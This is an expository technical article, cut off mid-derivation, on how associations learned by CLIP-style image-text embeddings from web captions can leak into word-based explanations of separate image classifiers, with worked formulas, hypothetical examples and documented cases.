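# Spurious associations in image-text embeddings and how they enter explanations of image classifiers

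## How image-text models are used to explain image classifiers

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn the image into a long list of numbers, called features or activations, and compute a score for each class from them. Few of these numbers correspond to anything a person would name, so researchers have built methods that describe a classifier's decisions in words. Many of these methods take the words from a second model, trained on captioned web images to match texts with pictures. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. The second model's own associations between words and pictures can appear in the explanation as if they were the classifier's. For example, an explanation can attach "cuddly" to an animal class even though the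 classifier never used any cue for it.

### What explanations are for

An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows what people hope to get from an explanation. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they had picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with explanations, 3 trusted it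 and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large shift, though the sample is small and part of the change could come from a second look, since everyone saw the plain photographs first.

The explanations came from LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME divides the photograph into patches, greys out random subsets of them, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to predict the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation, which is derived entirely from the classifier's outputs. The students supplied the word "snow" after looking at these patches.

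This worked because the explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads one alongside a prediction of reoffending. They also hold that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information.

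Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be run on the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that could use at most ten features for any one input, so that the features used were known, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. *FACE* (2025) describes a test for concept explanations that deletes the supposedly important concepts from the network's features, one after another, and measures how far accuracy drops. In *FaCT* (2025), Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues write that concept explanations of already trained networks are not always faithful. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits such explanations on medical images, found that their reliability depended strongly on which concept was tested.

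### Concepts as directions

Highlighted patches show where something relevant is in an image, but not which of its properties matter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. A concept explanation instead names a property, such as "striped" or "indoors", and includes a number that measures how much the property matters to a class.

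*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to get that number. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's class "zebra". She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations $f_l(x)$ that each image $x$ produces at some layer $l$. She then fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. It represents "striped" as a direction in the network's feature space.

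Next she measures what a small step in that direction does to the class score. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the score of class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

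If the derivative of the zebra score in the "striped" direction is positive, moving the features slightly in that direction raises the zebra score. The concept's own score is the fraction of all images in the class for which the derivative is positive. Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times (typically 500) against different random photographs and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half. This check removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer.

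The method identified "red" as important for classifying fire engines, "arms" for dumbbells, and "female" for aprons, which an auditor would want to know.

A vector built from example images reflects whatever the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues built one for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. Stray associations therefore also occur in methods that don't use text, but with these methods the analyst has the example images and can look at them.

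Example images for each concept can be hard to collect. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for the dumbbells. In medicine, clinicians have to label the images, as Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) point out in *TextCAVs*, and a new concept can't be tested until someone has gathered and annotated images for it. *TextCAVs* tested 5,000 sentences from radiology reports as concepts for a single chest X-ray classifier. At thirty images per sentence, that would have required 150,000 images.

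### CLIP-style models

CLIP offered a way around this because it turns any phrase into a vector that one can compare with images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length called embeddings. The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, and nobody annotated the images specifically for training. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. One reason they give for not training the model to predict captions word for word is the wide variety of descriptions, comments and other text that accompanies images online.

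They trained it to match captions with images instead. The measure of a match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ it is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. Take a batch of $N$ pairs and write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal of this $N \times N$ table, and the other $N^2 - N$ entries are mismatches. The symmetric contrastive loss is

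$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right].$$

The left fraction is the probability that the model gives to image $i$'s own text among all the texts in the batch. The right fraction is the probability that it gives to text $i$'s own image among all the images. Training lowers the loss by moving the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each caption's own image was compared with 32,767 others.

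The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. CLIP learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability.

The textbook-style *Generative Models* (2026) describes pair identity as the only supervision. The loss has no term that distinguishes a word for something visible in the picture from a word that merely tends to accompany such pictures.

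Later models have changed the details more than the principle. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) trains the model to decide separately whether each image and text match, instead of comparing each pair with the others in the batch. *TIPSv2* (2026) keeps CLIP's loss, adds two others that need no text, and trains on synthetic captions as well as web captions. According to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), contrastive training of two encoders on noisy web pairs is still the dominant way to learn visual features that transfer to new tasks.

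A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", and CLIP embeds the resulting texts and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, this method reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

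The vector for a word depends on the words around it. "Boxer" on its own could mean a dog or an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the template helped on a dataset of pet breeds.

### Words in place of example images

A text encoder can produce a vector for a new concept from a phrase in a single pass. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, call their version "example-free" for this reason. CLIP's vectors are not in the classifier's feature space, so these methods also learn an alignment map, usually a linear function, to translate between the two spaces. An analyst can then try hundreds of phrases in an afternoon. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) also uses a language model and a vision-language model to write the list of candidate phrases, called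 the concept bank.

Nicolson and colleagues' method took third place in a 2024 competition to find faults that the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers. The team used the method to identify all four of the secret faults. The organisers' report, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), lists quick testing of arbitrary concepts as an advantage of the method.

Another line of work puts the concepts inside the classifier. The concept bottleneck model described by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns image $x$ into concept scores, such as "bone spurs" for a knee X-ray or "wing colour" for a bird, and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. A radiologist can therefore correct a score by hand and see how the prediction changes. On knee X-rays such models did as well as ordinary networks; on 200 bird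 species the best of them had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Training again requires concept labels, in this case ten radiological ratings per knee and 112 attributes for the birds. Koh and colleagues also warn that a model can achieve high concept accuracy by relying on spurious correlations if the validation data share them. Later designs avoid the need for concept labels by using CLIP to supply the scores.

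### Two models, two training sets

Using a CLIP-style model to explain a trained classifier in words involves two models: the explained classifier, whose decisions the explanation should describe, and the reference embedding, the CLIP-style space that connects features to words. In the ImageNet experiment of Nicolson and colleagues, the explained classifier is a ResNet-50 that learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs without captions, and the reference embedding is CLIP. In their chest X-ray experiment, the classifier learned from hospital images, and the reference embedding is BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medicine.

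CLIP can be used both as a classifier and as a tool for explaining other classifiers, and the two roles are easy to confuse. *TextCAM* (2025) distinguishes methods that interpret CLIP from its own method, which aims to explain purely visual models. If CLIP's embedding associates "snow" with wolves, "snow" may well belong in an explanation of CLIP's own decision, but the association is not evidence of how a ResNet-50 classifies images.

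Moayeri and colleagues give the best reason to expect that CLIP's text embeddings can describe what other image classifiers represent. They found that a linear map from the features of quite different networks to CLIP's space works well enough for those networks to recognise classes from their names, which suggests that the networks represent images in similar ways. This is good evidence that the mapping preserves information about classes, but weaker evidence that a particular word names something the classifier uses.

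For the ImageNet class "bullfrog", the top concepts reported by Nicolson and colleagues include "green frog", "boreal toad", "musk turtle" and "snapping turtle". They take the lists as a sign of reliable explanations because every concept relates to its class. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a check of plausibility. The turtles may be listed because the ResNet-50 has similar features for frogs and turtles, or merely because CLIP places the two words close together, and the explanations alone don't show which is the case.

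Some of their chest X-ray results look odder, such as a sentence about the position of a feeding tube ranking among the top sentences for a collapsed lung. Nicolson and colleagues say such results may arise because the classifier really uses unexpected features, because the conversion between the two models is imperfect, or because the gradients are noisy, and that it is difficult to tell which. They do not mention associations in the reference embedding, which would carry over even if the conversion were perfect.

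Some of these associations can be traced to the captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple counts of what occurs together in a public set of web images and captions predict 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on it. Such associations can also enter explanations. If the wolf experiment had shown students a list of CLIP's words instead of image patches, "snow" might have been on the list only because wolves and snow share captions on the web. The students would have been right that this classifier relied on snow, but only by luck, because they would have concluded the same about a classifier that ignored it. An explanation whose words come from the reference embedding can therefore reflect that embedding's associations rather than the classifier's.

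## What makes an association spurious

A word such as "snow" in an explanation can come from the classifier being explained, the reference embedding or both. Three questions determine which: whether the word correctly describes the image, whether the classifier uses a cue for it, and whether the reference embedding would make the word rank high for this class even if the classifier used no such cue.

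| Does the image show it? | Does the classifier use a cue for it? | Does the embedding supply it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A correct word that would have appeared anyway, such as "striped" for a tiger |
| Yes | Yes | No | A real cue that the explanation will probably miss |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | A real cue that misfires, such as "snow" when the wolf classifier responds to pale sand |
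| Yes | No | Yes | A leak of a true word, such as "whiskers" for a classifier that relies only on stripes |
| No | No | Yes | A leak of a spurious association, such as "cuddly" for a wild tiger |
| Yes or no | No | No | An error from another source, such as a poor alignment map |

A leak is an association from the reference embedding that appears in an explanation as if it were the classifier's. A word can be a leak even if it correctly describes the image. If a classifier recognises tigers by their stripes alone, "whiskers" in the explanation is a leak, even though every tiger in the photographs has them. An auditor who believes the explanation will expect the classifier to need a face, and will fail to predict that it labels a striped blanket "tiger".

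An association in the embedding is spurious if it reflects how captions pair a word with a kind of image rather than what the image shows. This definition applies whether or not anyone uses the embedding to explain anything. A spurious association can harm only explanations that draw on it. Sound associations, such as the one between tigers and whiskers, can also leak into an explanation.

The three questions also need different evidence. Looking at the photograph is enough to check whether most words are true. To find out what the classifier uses, one has to change the cue and watch the output, and to find out what the embedding supplies, one has to rank the same words without the classifier. Someone who has only the explanation and the photographs can therefore notice a false word, but cannot tell whether a true word came from the embedding rather than the classifier.

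### Pets, wolves and tigers

Suppose an explanation attaches "pet", "cuddly" and "friendly" to the classes "beagle", "wolf" and "tiger". The words fail in different ways, which affects how one would test them.

"Pet" is true of most beagles that people photograph, but it describes a relation to an owner, which isn't visible in the animal. A beagle looks the same the day before its adoption as the day after. "Friendly" describes a temperament, which a viewer can guess from posture in a photograph but can't confirm. It is also true only of typical beagles, since some bite. "Cuddly" describes partly how the animal looks (soft fur, a round face) and partly the viewer's wish to cuddle it.

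Collars and sofas, by contrast, are visible, and an explanation that names them may be true of many beagle photographs. But they are part of the animal's usual surroundings, not part of the animal. An analyst can find the proportion of images in a class that show a collar by counting them.

"Pet" is almost always false of a wolf. An embedding could still associate the two even if no caption described a wolf as a pet, because wolves look like huskies, and an image encoder that places the two animals close together will also place wolves near the words used for huskies. Tigers could acquire the association through tabby cats, which have similar stripes and face shapes, or through plush tigers, which are common toys. These explanations are guesses, but "pet" would be false of a wild animal in a forest however the association arose.

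None of this shows whether the classifier uses a cue for the word, and for "cuddly" it isn't obvious what such a cue would be. Suppose a tiger classifier responds to soft fur, and the explanation lists "cuddly". Changing the fur would change the score, so it seems fairer to call the word a bad name for a real cue than a leak. But almost every adjective has some visible correlate, so someone defending an explanation can usually find one afterwards. The analyst therefore has to list the visible correlates before the test (such as soft fur, a round head and a person's arms around the animal) and count the word as a leak if the classifier responds to none of them.

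### Is "pet" spurious for a dog?

The association between "dog" and "pet" is arguably not spurious. Dogs are the standard example of a pet, and the association is part of what people know about them. ConceptNet, a database of links between words, has "pet" as the third most strongly related word for "cat", after "feline" and "animal". Radford and colleagues also improved CLIP's accuracy on pet breeds by adding "pet" to the prompt template.

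One argument for calling the association between dogs and "pet" spurious is that a photograph of a dog doesn't show whether it has an owner. A stray and a pet of the same breed can look nearly identical, and a system that attaches "pet" to both has learned about the dogs that people photograph and caption. "Pet" also separates dogs from lorries but not beagles from coonhounds, so it is unlikely to explain why a classifier chose one breed over another.

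"Pet" is better seen as a reasonable association for the word "dog" but a spurious one for a picture of a dog with no sign of an owner. This question matters less for an explanation than it seems to, because if the classifier uses no collar, lead, sofa or other sign of domestic life, "pet" is a leak whether or not the association is spurious.

### Documented cases

The cuddly tiger is a hypothetical example. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) report in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* that, for the bluetick coonhound, a dog breed, the concepts CLIP's two encoders share describe a visible part, the snout, as wrinkled, long or pointy.

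The candidate phrases came from GPT-3.5, a language model prompted for useful visual features of each ImageNet class. Its pooled answers gave 4,229 phrases. Any phrase can be matched to any class, so "can be hung from a tree", written for a swing, can be matched to a monkey. The method selects phrases in two ways. With the image encoder, it circles part of the animal in red and takes the phrases whose embeddings are most similar to that of the circled image. With the text encoder, it takes the phrases most similar to the name of the predicted class and does not use the image, so a phrase selected this way for a bluetick coonhound shows only that CLIP places it near the words "bluetick coonhound".

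Even if a phrase such as "friendly dog" did arrive that way, it would not be a leak, because the classifier that Sammani and Deligiannis explain is CLIP itself. It would also be unclear how much "friendly" contributed to the match, since the phrase could score high on a photograph of a dog because it contains "dog". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes this problem for phrases that contain the full class name, such as "laysan albatross, which is a…". When the names were left in, how well a set of phrases matched the images had no consistent relation to how accurately it classified them. Comparing the score of "friendly dog" with those of "dog" and "unfriendly dog" would isolate the effect of the adjective.

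CLIP associates words about pets with how dogs look. Tech4Animals, a research group at the University of Haifa, describes preliminary experiments that compared dog photographs with fifty phrases. White dogs were the best match for "adoptable dog" and "I want to adopt this dog". Whether a dog is up for adoption has nothing to do with its colour, although colour may influence people's preferences. The experiments did not use CLIP to explain another classifier, so they are evidence only about the embedding.

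Descriptions of a wild relative are weaker evidence. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to tune a language model to write the descriptions that a CLIP-style model prefers. After 20 batches of tuning for CLIP, the language model described the African hunting dog, a wild species, as a "graceful and beautiful breed", which sounds like text written for dog owners. But that early in training, the wording may still be the language model's own. The version tuned for SigLIP, another CLIP-style model, also wrote "breed" after 100 batches.

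*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to locate named concepts in the features of a classifier other than CLIP. For an ImageNet vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the concept "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile, and "playful cubs" highlighted the whole frame of a bear photograph. Crocodiles are cold-blooded, but a photograph can't show this. The phrase still reached the concept list, although the prompt for candidate phrases had asked only for visible attributes.

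Little can be inferred from where these concepts landed, since "large ears", a visible feature, also spread over the elephant's whole head. Akash and colleagues attribute the scatter to the transformer's architecture, which they also use to explain why removing concepts barely changed the model's predictions. The example shows that an invisible property can enter a concept explanation, but not whether the classifier used a cue for it.

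The clearest documented false association is between people and dolls. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites CLIP's image embeddings as short lists of words. For the ImageNet class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh most common word, although every image showed a real person. The paper suggests a bias in CLIP's representations or in how its training captions describe people in kimonos. ConceptNet also lists "doll" as the second most strongly related word for "person", so the link may not be specific to kimonos. In either case, explanations of a kimono classifier that rely on CLIP will probably include "doll".

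### Shortcuts, social bias and ambiguous words

A shortcut is a cue that the classifier does use, so an explanation that names it is correct. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) lists words that may describe the errors of a blond-hair classifier trained on celebrity photographs. The classifier correctly identified 86.0% of blond people overall but only 38.2% of those in the subgroup "man". Deleting "man" from the explanation as a spurious association from CLIP would hide a real weakness of the classifier.

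The same list shows the risk of relying on CLIP scores alone to identify bias. Each word has a CLIP score, and higher scores are meant to indicate stronger bias. "Artist" and "comedy" both scored 0.16, but the classifier's accuracy was 69.6% on the "artist" subgroup and 88.2% on the "comedy" subgroup, the latter slightly above its overall accuracy.

A social bias is an association that harms a group of people, and it can occur in either the classifier or CLIP. The blond-hair classifier has such a bias in the cues it uses. If an apron classifier relied only on the shape of the cloth and CLIP added "woman" to its explanation, the bias would be CLIP's, but the explanation would attribute it to the classifier. Changing the classifier would not fix this. Most associations that leak from CLIP into explanations, such as "cuddly" for a tiger, involve no social bias.

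An explanation that uses an ambiguous word may be right in a sense that the reader doesn't have in mind. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, "benefit" was the fifth most common word for the class "face powder". The word seems meaningless there unless the reader knows that Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose name is on the products in the images. "Boxer" can mislead in the same way. Spelling out the intended meaning fixes an ambiguity, but it can't fix the use of "pet" for a wild tiger, because the word isn't true of the tiger in any sense.

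### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

Concept association bias is the phenomenon most similar to the leak, since it comes from the same kind of learned link. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) used photographs of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetables on white backgrounds to make 494 images, each showing two different kinds side by side. They completed the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is…" with each of five colours and took the version that CLIP matched best to the image as its answer.

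CLIP chose the right colour in 92.9% of cases when the picture showed a single object. When it showed two, CLIP chose the colour of the named object in 1.1% of cases and the colour of the other object in 93.2%. For example, it chose purple for a lemon beside an eggplant. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

Yamada and colleagues explain this by treating the image and the text as two unordered bags of concepts. The image contains the concepts lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. In the text, "lemon" already covers yellow because the two are strongly associated. Adding "purple" covers part of the eggplant, while adding "yellow" covers nothing new. A sentence about a purple lemon therefore matches the whole image better than a true sentence about a yellow one.

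A control experiment supports this account. The team generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, so that the names no longer accounted for the colours. With two objects in the picture, CLIP chose the named object's colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's in 51.7%. It still failed to connect colours to objects, but it no longer strongly favoured the wrong object's colour. The same pattern appeared when the team tested parts instead of colours ("the plant has leaves") on 356 images of pairs of objects. Weaker associations between words also produced a smaller bias, though the trend was noisy.

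The training objective seems to matter a good deal. OFA, a model trained only to generate text, chose the named object's colour in 85.5% of cases and the other object's in 7.8%. Models trained with a contrastive loss, as CLIP-style reference embeddings are, had the strongest bias. Using a larger image encoder in CLIP made little difference. The models differ in more than the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

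In the lemon error, purple is in the picture but on a different object, whereas a tiger can be associated with "cuddly" even when nothing else is in the frame. The two errors can also combine. In a photograph of a wolf next to a dog, "friendly" could come from the dog, and the explanation could attach it to the wolf. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows that an associated word can stand in for an object. If "purple" can partly account for an eggplant, "pet" can presumably do the same for a dog.

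### A formal definition, and where it stops

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the term "multimodal spurious bias" and illustrates it with a photograph of a landbird captioned "a photo of a landbird". The caption does not mention the land in the background. After training on many such pairs, CLIP may align the caption with the background instead of the bird, and then match a waterbird on land with the landbird caption.

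Let $v$ be the embedding of the image, $u$ the embedding of the text, and $u_s$ a feature that the text leaves out, such as "land background". The model has a multimodal spurious bias relevant to $u_s$ if

$$p(v \mid u) \approx p(v \mid u, u_s) \quad \text{and} \quad p(u \mid v) \approx p(u \mid v, u_s).$$

Once the caption is known, adding "land background" hardly changes the probability the model assigns to each image. The same is true of the probability it assigns to each caption once the image is known. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that $p(u_s \mid u) \approx 1$ and $p(u_s \mid v) \approx 1$, so the model treats the background as nearly certain given either the caption or the image.

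That near certainty implies the two conditions, but not the reverse. A feature irrelevant to both the image and the caption, such as the day of the week, also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it satisfies the definition even when no bias is present. The definition must include the near certainty to pick out only the intended cases.

A theorem then concludes that the model will favour the wrong class. Take a waterbird photographed on land, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the texts for "landbird" and "waterbird". The derivation arrives at

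$$\frac{p(u_1 \mid v)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} \approx \frac{p(u_s \mid u_1)\, p(u_1)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} > 1.$$

The inequality depends on $p(u_2 \mid v) \approx 0$, which the proof bases on the near certainty of the land background. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because it means that the model gives the correct class almost no probability. Measured accuracy is better evidence of the bias. On Waterbirds, a test set in which both kinds of bird appear on both kinds of background, one large CLIP model had an average accuracy of 88.6%, but an accuracy of 27.6% on its worst combination of bird and background.

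The definition suits *SAGE*'s purpose, which is to choose prompts that make CLIP a more robust classifier. It covers usual surroundings well, such as "sofa" for a dog or "land background" for a landbird. It could also include "pet", because $u_s$ is a text feature and need not be visible, but this means it can't distinguish a background that the image shows from a property that no image could show. The definition also requires near certainty, which is too strict for explanations. A method that lists the top five words can include "cuddly" for a tiger if the word scores only slightly higher than the other candidates, even when the association is far from certain.

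The larger gap is that the definition involves only one model. CLIP both makes the association and classifies the bird, so the error appears as a wrong label. In a leak, the classifier being explained may label every tiger correctly, and only the explanation is wrong. Defining that error also requires a condition on the classifier: the word keeps its high score in the explanation even though removing every agreed cue for it doesn't change the classifier's output.

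## How captions on the web create the associations

CLIP learned from captions, and people who write captions mention only what seems worth mentioning. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. In an example from *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), people describe a yellow scooter as yellow but don't mention the color of a bunch of bananas, because bananas are usually yellow.

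Captions leave out many of the objects in a photograph. Misra and colleagues used COCO, a collection of photographs with captions and separate labels for the objects in each picture. Of the 73 kinds of object they compared, captions mentioned the most neglected one about half as often as it appeared. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports a rough estimate from 500 densely labelled photographs, in which captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of the 8.04 main objects.

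Captions also contain words for things that the picture doesn't show. The model that Misra and colleagues propose covers both cases. For an image $x$ and a word $w$,

$$P(w \text{ mentioned} \mid x) = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{visible}, x)\,P(\text{visible} \mid x) + P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{not visible}, x)\,P(\text{not visible} \mid x).$$

A system trained directly on captions learns what people would write about a picture, which depends on both what the picture shows and what people choose to mention. Misra and colleagues trained a network to estimate these two factors separately, and this doubled the baseline's performance on tags from the photo site Flickr. CLIP's loss does not separate them.

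Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers try to be relevant and to say no more than necessary. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog writes "a cat and a dog", because "left of" would suggest that the position matters. To see how often such words appear, they searched LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion web images with captions, and checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation shown in the picture and another 0.1% contain a real negation. By comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions.

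This research explains why "short muzzle" is rare in captions but does much less to explain why "cuddly" is common. The likely reasons are that owners write about animals they love, and that shops and shelters write to attract buyers and adopters. Some evidence, though only for pictures of people, suggests that the tone of captions depends on the picture. Girrbach and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a smaller public set, and found that 21% of the non-neutral captions for pictures of women were negative, compared with 33% for pictures of men.

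### From counts to similarities

The contrastive loss turns these habits of writing into distances between embeddings. Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability that a pair drawn from the corpus consists of image $x$ and text $y$, and let $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ be the probabilities of drawing each on its own. The ratio

$$r(x, y) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

is 1 if the two occur together as often as chance would predict, and 20 if they do so twenty times as often.

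Now take one image $x$ and the $N$ texts in its batch. One text belongs to the image. The others come from other pairs, so they are random draws from $p(y)$. Someone who knew all these probabilities could use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each text is to be the right one:

$$P(\text{text } j \text{ is the match}) = \frac{p(y_j \mid x)\prod_{k \neq j} p(y_k)}{\sum_{l} p(y_l \mid x)\prod_{k \neq l} p(y_k)} = \frac{r(x, y_j)}{\sum_{l} r(x, y_l)}.$$

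The second step divides the top and the bottom by the product of all the $p(y_k)$.

CLIP's own estimate has the same form, with $e^{s(x, y_j)/\tau}$ in place of $r(x, y_j)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ the temperature. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. This requires

$$\frac{s(x, y)}{\tau} = \log r(x, y) + a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the image, since it cancels when one compares texts for the same image.

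The loss also has a second half, which starts from a text and looks for its image (*DiffCLIP* (2025) writes the two halves out separately). The same argument gives $s(x, y)/\tau = \log r(x, y) + b(y)$, where $b(y)$ depends only on the text. Both equations can hold only if $a(x)$ and $b(y)$ are the same constant $c$, so the ideal similarity is

$$s(x, y) = \tau\,\big[\log r(x, y) + c\big].$$

The logarithm of $r$ is called pointwise mutual information. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) reaches the same result for this loss.

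Averaged over real pairs, $\log r$ gives the mutual information between images and texts, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that the mutual information between their embeddings is at least $\log N - \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Training that lowers the loss therefore raises this lower bound, whether the shared information concerns the shape of an ear or the mood of the person writing the caption.

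Real encoders only approximate the ideal, because their vectors have too few entries to store a separate value for every pair, and a pair that never occurs would need a similarity of minus infinity. The formula also applies to whole captions, while an explanation usually needs a score for a word. However, the ratio computed from counts for a group of images and a group of captions equals the average of $r$ over one random image and one random caption from those groups. How often "cuddly" occurs with dogs is therefore a reasonable guide to the score of "cuddly" for a dog.

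### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs. The counts below are invented.

| Word and picture | Captions with the word | Pictures of this kind | Expected together by chance | Actually together | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cuddly", dog | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 | 3.0 |
| "short muzzle", dog | 50 | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| "yellow", banana | 30,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 75 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
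| "cuddly", wolf | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

"Cuddly" ranks above "short muzzle" for dogs, although only the muzzle is a visible part of the animal. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest CLIP allows, the difference of 1.4 between the logarithms becomes a difference of 0.014 in cosine, which is small but enough to determine their ranking.

Rarity alone does not explain why "short muzzle" has the lower ratio. If everyone mentioned muzzles ten times as often, the 50 captions would become 500 and the 5 with dogs would become 50, so the ratio would still be 5. Omission lowers the ratio only when people omit the word more for one kind of picture than for others. For example, the bananas are all yellow, but people save the word for things that could have been another colour, so "yellow" occurs with bananas less often than chance would predict. Rarity does make the estimate unreliable,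 since three fewer captions of dogs with short muzzles would cut the ratio from 5 to 2.

Image-text models are good at matching objects with their usual colours, although the counts alone suggest that CLIP should be poor at matching bananas with "yellow". Even the CLIP model that called lemons purple beside an eggplant was usually right about single objects. Kamath and colleagues attribute this success to colours looking much the same on different objects, so a model can learn "yellow" from scooters and apply it to bananas. An encoder therefore generalises from similar pictures rather than just storing counts, which can also lead it to associate "cuddly" with a wolf.

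### Wolves that look like dogs

The table gives "cuddly" a ratio of 0.5 for wolves, so an ideal similarity would place the word below average for them. But the image encoder also places wolves near dogs, because they look alike. Let $u_d$ and $u_w$ be the embeddings of a dog and a wolf, scaled to length 1, let $v$ be that of "cuddly", and let $k$ be the cosine similarity between the two animals. The wolf's embedding splits into a part along the dog's and a part along a direction $e$ perpendicular to it, so

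$$u_w \cdot v = k\,(u_d \cdot v) + \sqrt{1 - k^2}\;(e \cdot v).$$

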